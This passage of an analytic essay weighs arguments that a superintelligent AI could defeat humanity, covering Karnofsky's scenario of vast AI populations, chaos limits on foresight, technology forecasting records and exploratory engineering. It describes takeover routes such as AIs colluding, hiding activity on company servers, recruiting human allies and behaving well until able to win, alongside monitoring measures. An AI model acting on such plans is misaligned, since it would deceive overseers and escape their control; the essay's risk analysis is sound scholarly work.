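In a passage Kraus quotes from their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". The comparison illustrates Vingean uncertainty. A cavalry officer who learned only that the enemy came from two centuries in the future couldn't have described a guided missile, but would have been right to expect defeat. By Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares think an artificial superintelligence would have a comparable advantage because it could draw on science people have not yet discovered, think thousands of times faster than people, hold far more in memory and copy itself in minutes.

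But modern soldiers would beat the soldiers of 1825 because they would arrive with weapons that many thousands of people had spent two centuries inventing and manufacturing, not because they are more intelligent. The regiment would easily beat one modern engineer who arrived in 1825 with no equipment and had to fight that afternoon. With ten years, a workshop and plenty of money, the engineer might help to equip an army that could defeat the regiment. The comparison is therefore persuasive about a conflict in which the AI already has superior technology. Whether the AI could get that technology in time, which is premise 2 of the argument, depends on limits set by experiments and computation.

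Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without superior technology or even superior intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that around 2036 developers build an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He considers only whether a population of these AIs could defeat humanity if they tried, not why they would want to.

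His argument depends on the fact that training an AI, which its developer pays for once, costs much more than running a copy. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, which might increase their number to billions.

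Karnofsky doesn't claim to know how AIs would win. They might recruit human allies with money, promises or threats, break into computer systems, or take over robots and weapons that people had already given them to operate. They might also develop new weapons, but his argument doesn't depend on this. He compares the situation to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would worry about such an enemy without knowing its plan.

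Humans already use or understand every method Karnofsky lists, so his argument avoids much of what critics find evasive about appeals to unknown methods. But it relies on other assumptions. The number of copies depends on the estimated costs of training and running an AI, and Karnofsky notes that assuming a later date would make it larger, which implies that an earlier date would make it smaller. Several hundred million AI workers would still be far fewer than the humans opposing them, and would at first own no property. They would also need some computers that humans couldn't shut down. Karnofsky suggests that allies could rent property for them, or that the AIs could disguise what they were doing on a company's own servers.

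His most important assumption is that the AIs would act together. If different AIs served different people, much of this population would be on humanity's side. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments offers no protection if the AIs share goals that conflict with human ones and cooperate with each other. That is true, but the argument depends mostly on whether they would. Kraus thinks that even imperfect alignment with human interests could prevent widespread collusion. They disagree about what AIs will want, which no estimate of the AIs' abilities or numbers can settle.

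### Chaos and the limits of foresight

Some events are unpredictable for any mind, however intelligent. Heninger and Johnson argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) using chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. After about ten days, detailed simulations predict it worse than historical averages do. Better measurements help, but with sharply diminishing returns.

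Pinball shows how quickly this happens. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. After n bounces, an initial uncertainty u has therefore become

**u × 5ⁿ**

An atom is about a ten-billionth of a metre across. If an uncertainty that small grows fivefold with each bounce, after 12 bounces it is 5¹², or about 244 million, times larger. That is 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a bumper. A player who knew the ball's position to within a millimetre could predict about two bounces before the uncertainty grew that large. Measuring the position to the width of an atom, ten million times more precisely, would let the player predict only ten more.

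AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) dismisses one kind of takeover story, in which an AI says a few carefully chosen words to its operator and sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control. It argues that something along the chain would be chaotic, and therefore too unpredictable for the plan to work. It also argues that an AI probably couldn't manipulate people by testing sentences on exact simulations of their brains, because some chaotic activity in neurons becomes unpredictable in less than a second. It concedes that much human behaviour is predictable anyway, and con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains.

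Chaos therefore rules out some methods, but we can forecast that an AI will succeed even if it hasn't foreseen everything. Leela has no forced win when it begins a game without a rook, so it makes the position difficult, waits for a mistake and adapts. Sotala similarly agrees that no AI could make a single plan for taking over the world that covered every contingency, but he thinks a superintelligence could respond to changing circumstances faster and better than its opponents.

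He also gives evidence that most people predict far less well than is possible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock co-led the Good Judgment Project, a team that entered a contest to forecast world events. Its best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than its other forecasters were about events 100 days away. This shows that it is possible to do better than the average forecaster, but not how much better than the best it is possible to do. Tetlock's earlier work found that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at forecasting politics over the long term, which may be an area where nobody can do well.

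Other critics say that the argument from chaos would also rule out things humans already do. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another LessWrong post, points out that humans also live in a chaotic world and still build things and carry out plans. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found almost all the regularities worth finding. The post adds that control can replace prediction. A double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the more control an agent has over events, the less it needs to forecast them.

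Controlling a chaotic system requires some means of acting on it, however. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their efforts every day as new uncertainties grew. An AI that already controlled factories and armies could steer events this way. An AI that could only send messages would have fewer ways to correct its course, so chaos would restrict an AI most at the beginning, when it had the least power.

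The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons. In Swedish data, doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. Barak and Edelman infer that humans helped by specialised AIs could compete with a superintelligence at long-term planning. AI Impacts emphasises chaos but doesn't regard it as a guarantee of safety. It finds Barak and Edelman's conclusion unlikely, since intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic situations and people are bad at many things that aren't chaotic. The Swedish figures might also mean only that leaders need charisma as well as intelligence.

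### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as ancient humans, but only modern humans can alter the planet's climate. The difference comes from knowledge, tools and institutions, which also explain why the cavalry regiment of 1825 lost.

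Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing. They divide the route to catastrophe into two steps. First, greater capability gives an AI more power, and then the powerful AI acts against human interests. Much work on superintelligence tries to prevent the second step by giving AIs the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather intervene at the first, through measures such as monitoring AIs and restricting their permissions. Kraus similarly suggests that AI companies could protect their models better against theft, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could continuously check a more capable AI's outputs and emails for signs of malice.

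They also doubt that chess is a good guide to the skill gaps that matter, because they think few real-world tasks leave as much room to improve on human performance. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not substantially outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people working in teams with simple software. Forecasting tournaments can test this prediction. If it is wrong, they lose one reason to expect a small gap, but the distinction between intelligence and power remains.

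Handicap chess supports part of their case, since every missing piece makes Leela easier to beat. But it also shows that withholding some power may not be enough. A grandmaster might reasonably think an extra knight is enough to beat Leela, but Lenderman scored only 3 points out of 18 with that advantage.

Karnofsky replies that an AI might not have to seize power. He expects companies to run huge numbers of AIs because they are profitable, to involve them in important decisions and perhaps to let them operate vehicles, robots and military drones. The AIs could behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grew, and act only once they could win. If he's right, people would gradually give the AIs the power they lacked at the start. Whether that happens depends more on what companies and governments let AIs control than on how intelligent the AIs become.

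## Methods that depend on facts nobody knows yet

Karnofsky's AIs would win by methods that people already use, such as bribery, hacking and patience. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say a superintelligence might well use something nobody has named. A method can be unnamed because nobody has thought of it, even though any expert would see its merit once somebody described it. It can also be unnamed because it depends on a fact nobody knows, in which case even a full description would leave experts unconvinced.

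### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem of missing facts with the example of cooling a house. Someone from the tenth century, asked how people a thousand years later might do it, could suggest building the house somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't suggest an air conditioner, and they wouldn't expect one to work even if they saw the exact blueprint, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the gas lose that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the air inside.

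Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it has effective options that we would not recognise as effective even if shown them, because we lack the facts on which they depend. In terms of probability, such an option satisfies two conditions:

**P(works | the plan, what we know) is low**

**P(works | the plan, what we know, the missing facts) is high**

Arbital distinguishes this kind of unpredictability from that of a chess program. Deep Blue's opponents knew every rule of chess, so they could check a winning line once they saw it, even if they were unlikely to find it themselves.

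The definition concerns what we would conclude from the plan alone. A tenth-century observer who had already watched the same engineer light a room without fire might reasonably expect the box of pipes to cool the house. A chess spectator reasons in the same way when Deep Blue gives up its queen. But the observer would have to trust the engineer's skill and know the engineer's goal, and people would not know the goal of an AI that hid it.

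Even under strong uncontainability, people might understand the method once it was explained to them. A patient teacher could explain an air conditioner to someone from the tenth century but not to a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a superintelligence would have methods that nobody could explain to a human even afterwards.

### Reasons to expect such methods, and reasons to doubt them

Yudkowsky describes two kinds of argument in favour. One starts from domains that are rich and poorly understood, such as human psychology. Much of it is unexplored, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. But swindlers and advertisers have searched it for a long time, which is some reason to think they have already found the easiest tricks.

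The other argument generalises from history. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, yet they could not have recognised many twentieth-century solutions. Yudkowsky asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This history is good evidence that important facts remain undiscovered. It is weaker evidence about what a single agent could do with them, because people in the twentieth century, like the modern army in the cavalry comparison, also had the tools that earlier generations had built up.

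Yudkowsky argues against strong uncontainability by pointing to domains that people understand well. Chemists have observed the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how they arise from the underlying physics, so we can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But this rules out only one method of making gold from lead. Physicists at CERN have made minute amounts by sending lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light, which knocks protons out of some of them. A chemist who knew no nuclear physics would have been wrong to conclude from the limits of reagents that lead could not be turned into gold.

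Yudkowsky also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems old and large enough for other civilisations to have spread widely, yet we see no sign of any. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel, aliens could have reached us from much further away, so their absence is evidence against such travel, though he calls this kind of evidence weak. If life is extremely rare, we would see nobody whatever physics allowed. The paradox also has little bearing on a method that works on one planet and leaves no trace visible from another star.

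Strong uncontainability is therefore most plausible where our knowledge is patchy and the agent isn't restricted to one domain. It is a stronger claim than premise 4 of the argument, which requires only that the agent has options nobody has thought of.

### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that future discoveries are unpredictable for logical reasons. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws that determine the course of history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the five steps that Popper gives in his preface:

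1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history that resembles theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails in its basic aim.

McDonough illustrates the move to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow finite resources. He was wrong because he couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food and managing land.

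Most of the dispute concerns step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself, since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", but he admitted that this was not a logical proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, quotes his description of a longer proof, which is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. That leaves open whether a more capable predictor could foresee someone else's discoveries. Vinge's principle is more relevant to a person trying to predict what a superintelligence will discover.

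Alasdair MacIntyre develops the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first person explains the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because they have just invented it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

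1. To predict an invention, one must say what it is.
2. If an invention consists of working out a radically new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it.
3. Therefore nobody can predict such an invention.

MacIntyre says "radically new" to allow for cases like Jules Verne's flying machines. Anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas, so he doesn't count a flying machine as radically new. By that standard, molecular nanotechnology probably isn't radically new either, since it combines familiar ideas about factories and molecules.

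The wheel differs from the air conditioner as an example because someone who hears a wheel described can see roughly why it would help, whereas someone from the tenth century could study the whole blueprint of an air conditioner and still not know what its inventor knew. MacIntyre's argument explains why our list of methods can't contain certain ideas, but it doesn't show that we would fail to recognise them if we saw them.

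MacIntyre's first premise is too strong, because someone can predict that people will solve a problem without knowing the solution. His Stone Age speaker could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Malthus could have predicted, without naming any methods, that farmers would find ways to grow more food. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Predictions like these are about the outcome, which is what people making the argument about superintelligence claim to know.

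Mises Wire prefers a more direct objection. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later but don't have now. By that definition we have none of it, but the definition doesn't show that there is any. Similarly, a professor might tell a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody knows the answers to questions they can't answer. That reason is trivially true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains such a question. Mises Wire still expects unforeseen discoveries to continue because there have been so many in the past, so the support for premise 4 comes from history rather than logic.

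MacIntyre's second argument relies on a theorem by the logician Alonzo Church, who proved that no procedure can determine, for every formula of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no program could pick out even some of the unproven formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow, because a program may identify some provable formulas without being able to judge every formula, just as Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs.

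McDonough also argues that historical predictions fail because people can read them and act to prevent the predicted outcome. This problem doesn't depend on unknown facts. Capitalists, for example, could read Marx's account of the flaws in capitalism and change their practices to prevent a revolution. Similarly, if people published a list of ways for an AI to take over and then guarded against everything on it, an AI would have reason to choose an unlisted method, even one that was otherwise slightly worse.

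### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford makes the historical case more carefully in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory because it was the best they could think of, while failing to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well. He calls these "unconceived alternatives". Later scientists thought of them and accepted them. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position, at least when they theorise about things they can't observe directly.

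One of Stanford's main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the matching parts of the offspring. On this theory, a mother's nose helps to cause her daughter's nose. According to Stanford, Darwin did not seriously consider that both noses might have a common cause in hereditary material passed down from one generation to the next, though nothing Darwin knew ruled this out.

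Critics reply that science has changed too much for this induction to work. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientific work has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent. If the total doubled every 20 years, seven-eighths of all scientific work would have been done in the last 60 years. Stanford's examples come mostly from the earlier period, when there were few scientists and their theories faced far fewer tests. On this view, theories that have survived recent decades of testing are much less likely to have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. Stanford has answered that a larger scientific profession isn't necessarily more imaginative, because peer review and competition for grants discourage researchers from exploring radical ideas.

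Stanford's argument concerns theories, and a new theory doesn't always provide new methods. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but engineers still use Newton's to build bridges because the two agree almost exactly at that scale. Quantum mechanics, however, made it possible to design transistors. Even if Stanford is right, we don't know how many of the missing theories would give an AI anything useful. But people can also overlook a method that requires no new theory, so Fahrbach's reply doesn't show that our list of methods is nearly complete.

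### Giving a probability to "something else"

A forecaster who lists the methods an AI might use can add a final entry for any method not listed. Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis. Without it, the forecaster would have to divide all the probability among the known methods, which would imply that no other method was possible.

The catch-all hypothesis, that the AI will use "something else", is hard to test. To learn from evidence, a forecaster has to judge how likely that evidence would be if a hypothesis were true. A forecaster testing the hypothesis that the AI will use nanotechnology can look for signs such as orders for particular laboratory equipment, but the catch-all predicts almost nothing specific, so hardly any observation made beforehand could count against it. Critics who call the appeal to unknown methods untestable are right about this.

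Past cases can still help estimate the chance that a solution will be of a new type. Suppose someone classified the solutions to 50 earlier engineering problems and found ten types that had occurred only once. A rule devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next solution will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of cases, which gives 10/50, or 20 percent. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, but people solved those, so a superintelligence would probably produce new types of solution more often than this estimate.

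A forecaster must also decide how to adjust probabilities when someone discovers a new option. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes probability from possibilities that the evidence rules out, whereas a discovery adds a possibility that had no probability of its own. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. It says that when people become aware of a new option, the options they already knew about should keep the same probabilities relative to each other.

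Suppose a forecaster knows of two methods, T and U, thinks T is twice as likely as U, and then learns of a third, W. The table shows how the probabilities might change, first without a catch-all and then with one.

| Option | No catch-all, before | No catch-all, after | Catch-all, before | Catch-all, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 67% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| U | 33% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| W | Not considered | 25% | Part of "something else" | 15% |
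| Something else | Not considered | Not considered | 70% | 55% |

T remains twice as likely as U in every case, as the rule requires. The forecaster without a catch-all has to take W's probability from T and U, so both earlier figures turn out to have been too high. The forecaster with a catch-all has already allowed for discoveries like W and can leave T and U unchanged. The rule doesn't determine how much probability W should receive or whether the catch-all should shrink. If W came as a complete surprise, the forecaster might reasonably expect more surprises and make the catch-all larger. Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine.

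The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that learning of a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose W is a cheaper version of T. An agent who would have chosen T might now choose W, but an agent who would have chosen U has no reason to change. The forecaster without a catch-all should then take all of W's 25 percent from T. That would leave T at about 42 percent and U at 33 percent, so T would no longer be twice as likely as U.

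A newly discovered rival may or may not make a known method less likely, depending on whether the forecaster had allowed for unknown rivals and which known methods the new one would replace. Anyone who says that a superintelligence would "probably" use something else is giving the catch-all a probability above 50 percent, and should be able to justify that figure.

### How well people have forecast technology

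Past forecasts are one source of evidence. Some predict only a capability, such as cheap communication across the world, while others also predict a method, such as communicating by satellite. Only the success rate for methods bears directly on whether a superintelligence would use T.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 percent counted as accurate, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016). The futurist Andy Hines also scored the list and judged that 49 percent of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25 percent were close. Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected 90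 to 95 percent to come true, though Muehlhauser notes that their wording is ambiguous.

Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 percent in each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials and aerospace. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication technologies were steadily becoming cheaper and more capable. Forecasters could extend such a trend without knowing which inventions would continue it.

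Kahn and Wiener's list mixes capabilities with methods. Their highest-rated forecast was of cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". It predicted the capability but only suggested methods. One of the lowest-rated forecasts was that people would use nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. People still excavate and mine, but by other means. Some forecasts of methods succeeded, including one that satellites would broadcast directly to home receivers. Albright's published hit rates group the forecasts by field and don't separate capabilities from methods.

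Japan's government-sponsored surveys provide a much larger sample. Roughly every five years since 1971, experts have predicted what science and technology will achieve over the next 30 years. They answer, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again, a procedure called the Delphi method. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports on the first five surveys, which covered 644 to 1,149 topics each. Later panels judged that about 70 percent of the topics had come true at least in part. Predictions about health, life science, security and the environment did relatively well, those about information technology often came true in full, and those about transport and energy did poorly.

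The 70 percent includes many partial successes. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, compares the surveys about 20 years after each took place. By then, 28 percent of the topics in the first survey had been fully realised, but only 10 percent of those in the fifth.

In one case, the Japanese surveys predicted the right capability but the wrong method. In 1971 the experts predicted a worldwide network for booking transport and hotels, and every later survey that Yokoo reviews also included services delivered over networks. None mentioned the Internet. The fifth survey, published in 1992, predicted that an international network based on ISDN, a way of sending data over digital telephone lines, would reach almost every country by 2004. Yokoo lists this prediction as unrealised because an alternative technology arrived.

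Yokoo also reports that an alternative technology was the stated reason for about 30 percent of the failed topics in the fourth and fifth surveys, although she doesn't make clear whether this covers every field or only information technology and electronics. If it covers every field, and about 30 percent of all topics failed, alternatives displaced roughly 9 percent of all topics. This probably underestimates how often forecasters name the wrong method, because many topics named only a capability, and no alternative method could have made those forecasts fail.

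Kott and Perconti are more optimistic in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from military writing of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score them. They counted a forecast as true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere, even experimentally. Forecasts about gathering and processing information again did much better than those about physical effects. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76 percent or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

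They recognise that a forecast may refer to a component, a complete system, or a capability that some unspecified system will provide. They told their experts to assume that each forecast referred to a system, but let them define the system by either its features or its abilities, so their score also combines methods with capabilities. They also excluded vague forecasts and treated "X may be possible if research goes well" as "X will be available", which could raise or lower the score.

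Hit rates fall sharply when a forecast must also get the date roughly right. Kott and Perconti cite earlier research in which a forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 percent of the predicted time, so a forecast for 20 years ahead could be off by up to six years. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years passed this test, but only 14 percent of those for longer periods did. Predicted dates can be too late as well as too early. Yokoo describes a survey in which experts predicted that scientists would first clone livestock from an ordinary body cell in 2015. Just after they had answered, in February 1997, scientists announced that they had already cloned Dolly the sheep this way.

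These studies measure what fraction of the innovations on a list came true, but the size of the catch-all depends on what fraction of the innovations that came true were on the list. This limitation matters more than the differences between their scoring rules. Kahn and Wiener got about 45 forecasts right. If there were 60 comparable innovations in that period, they foresaw three-quarters of them, but if there were 450, they foresaw only a tenth. A better test would ask experts to list every method they could think of for each of several problems, then check years later whether the method people adopted was on the list. Even then, the experts would be predicting the work of other humans, which is presumably easier than predicting the work of a superintelligence.

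An outcome is easier to predict than a method only when a capable agent is trying to bring it about and forecasters know enough about that agent's goal. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in that period had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specific expertise didn't help. This seems to conflict with the idea that outcomes are easier to predict than methods, but the effects of a technology on society are often nobody's goal. No one designed the car to produce suburbs, for example, so nobody was correcting course to make sure they appeared.

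## How a technology can be shown to be possible before it can be built

Some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts failed because people found a cheaper alternative or didn't want the technology. Whether the laws of nature permit a machine is a narrower question, because it doesn't depend on tastes or budgets. People have sometimes answered it decades before anyone could build the machine, either by finding something in nature that already does the job or by calculating how a design would perform. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to premise 1 of the argument, that the example technology T is physically possible.

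### Examples in nature

Birds proved that something heavier than air can fly. Inventors' designs failed for centuries, but nobody who had seen a bird could reasonably claim that physics ruled out flight. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument with algae. An alga is a microscopic solar-powered factory that copies itself, typically in ten to twenty hours, though one recently developed strain takes just over two. It contains ribosomes, which read a strand of messenger RNA and join amino acids in the order it specifies, so different instructions produce different proteins. Self-copying machines that run on sunlight and general-purpose assemblers that follow instructions therefore already exist, though they may sound like the least plausible parts of molecular nanotechnology.

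Ribosomes make only proteins. Some of those proteins help to make other materials, such as bone and wood, but no organism builds machinery out of diamond. An example in nature is conclusive proof only that what it does is possible. Anyone who expects machines to do much better than cells needs a reason to think evolution stopped well short of what physics allows.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons why evolution can miss designs that engineers could build. Evolution is slow. By their figures, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 percent takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6 percent chance of spreading at all. Evolution also can't plan ahead. If an improvement requires five genes together, and 10 percent of the population carries each one, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. Evolution therefore probably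 can't make a mechanical arm that is useless until it is complete, though an engineer can. Proteins hold their folded shapes mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, perhaps because small mutations are more likely to change a loosely bound molecule in a useful way. Human engineers have already surpassed evolution in some respects, such as by making transistors that switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

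A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005), a debate printed in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, accepted that biology proves some radical form of nanotechnology is possible, but denied that it proves Drexler's version is. Drexler's diamond machines would have stiff parts, like scaled-down gears and bearings. The machines in cells are floppy and work in surroundings dominated by Brownian motion, the random jostling from nearby molecules. On this view, cells work on different principles from Drexler's machines, so engineers could not build his machines simply by improving on cells. The case for stiff machines therefore has to rest mostly on calculation.

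### Designing what nobody can build yet

Drexler calls this kind of calculation exploratory engineering. In ordinary engineering a design leads to a product, whereas here, as LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* puts it, the design leads to an understanding of what a future manufacturing process could produce. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a system that known physics can model.
2. Where a quantity is uncertain, assume a value that makes the task harder.
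3. Leave wide safety margins, so that the design still works if the calculations are somewhat wrong.
4. Claim only that something at least this good can exist.

The first step excludes a lot. Computer scientist Nick Szabo's *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), which uses Drexler's other name for the method, rules out wormholes because the physics is too new. It also rules out dramatic breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting, which would require a theory nobody has demonstrated. The fourth step makes the work easier than it sounds. An engineer about to build a bridge needs to know quite accurately how it will behave, but someone who wants a lower bound only needs to be sure that the true figure is no worse than the calculated one.

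This is why exploratory designs often look clumsy. Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic ones. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle later studied a less conservative design and calculated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. Drexler also sketched a mechanical arm that would have needed millions of atoms, and a later attempt at an atom-by-atom design for such an arm used 2,596.

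The standard success story is the space rocket. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation in 1903 that relates a rocket's gain in speed, Δv, to the speed of its exhaust, u, and its mass before and after burning its fuel:

**Δv = u × ln(mass before / mass after)**

Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a single-stage rocket must weigh 23 times as much at launch as when it reaches orbit, so 96 percent of its launch mass is propellant. If tanks and engines account for another 8 percent, it can't reach orbit even without cargo. If two stages each supply half the Δv, each needs to be only 79 percent propellant, which leaves 13 percent for whatever it carries after the same 8 percent for tanks and engines. The first stage carries the second, so about 1.7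 percent of the launch mass reaches orbit as cargo.

People could do this arithmetic long before anyone could build the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler explaining that engineers in the early twentieth century understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, but lacked the skills to make such vehicles. Those who studied the question were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper.

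Drexler used the same approach to design solar sails, which would propel a spacecraft with the pressure of sunlight. In *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, the historian Patrick McCray (2015) quotes Drexler's description of exploratory engineering as "designing things that we can't yet build". McCray saw the coming test flight of a sail built by the Planetary Society as a sign that people could now build them, but Japan's IKAROS spacecraft had already sailed on sunlight in 2010.

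Two successes don't show how often the method works. People remember Tsiolkovsky because rockets did reach orbit, and might have forgotten an equally careful design with a hidden flaw. A sound design also doesn't mean that anyone will build it. The Fourmilab website's review of Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* gives the example of a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator. With unlimited money and a few decades, engineers could almost certainly build one, but nobody has a good enough reason to.

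### Feynman's cube of books

The physicist Richard Feynman applied similar reasoning to information storage in his 1959 lecture *Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. He first proposed printing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin by shrinking it 25,000 times. The smallest dots in its pictures would still be 32 atoms across, and people could read the text with the electron microscopes of the day.

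He then considered storing text as code inside a block of metal. He assumed that the world's libraries held 24 million different books, each as long as a volume of the encyclopaedia, which came to about 10¹⁵ bits. To be conservative, he supposed that each bit would need a cube of 5 by 5 by 5 atoms, or 125 atoms, which he rounded to 100. A smaller group might lose its information as atoms drifted. The whole library would need 10¹⁷ atoms, or a cube with about 460,000 atoms along each side. At a quarter of a nanometre per atom, the cube is about 0.12 millimetres wide, close to Feynman's figure of 1/200 of an inch.

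Feynman had an example from nature as well as a calculation. DNA stores information using about 50 atoms per bit, half as many as he had allowed.

Ordinary memory cards have not reached the storage density Feynman described. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his cube with a two-terabyte microSD card, which holds 17.6 trillion bits, or one fifty-seventh of his library. They put the card's storage element at 0.6 millimetres on each side. That would give it about 100 times the volume of the cube, so the cube would be about 6,000 times denser. They say Feynman came within three orders of magnitude of what engineers achieved, but 6,000 is closer to four. The result also depends heavily on what counts as the storage element. If the complete card is counted, at 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres, the cube is more than four million times denser.

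None of this counts against Feynman's bound, since he told his audience he was describing what the laws of physics allow, not how to do it. He was less accurate about timing. He imagined telling the librarian at Caltech, his university, that in ten years all 120,000 of her volumes could fit on one library card. By his assumptions, that is about 5 trillion bits. It took more than fifty years to fit that much on a microSD card, which can now hold three times as much. Engineers also used a different method, storing the bits as electric charge rather than as tiny patterns of metal.

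### Freitas's artificial blood cell

In 1998, Robert Freitas, a researcher in medical nanotechnology, published a design for an artificial red blood cell called a respirocyte. He described it again in *Respirocytes* (2002). It is a sphere one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide, built from 18 billion atoms, with separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water. Small rotating pumps, powered by glucose from the blood and controlled by a simple onboard computer, load oxygen in the lungs and release it in the tissues.

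The respirocyte's tanks would hold gas at 1,000 atmospheres. Natural red cells hold oxygen at the equivalent of 0.51 atmospheres and release only about a quarter of it. Freitas calculated that his device would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as red cells do, and that someone with half a litre of respirocytes in the blood could hold their breath at rest for 3.8 hours.

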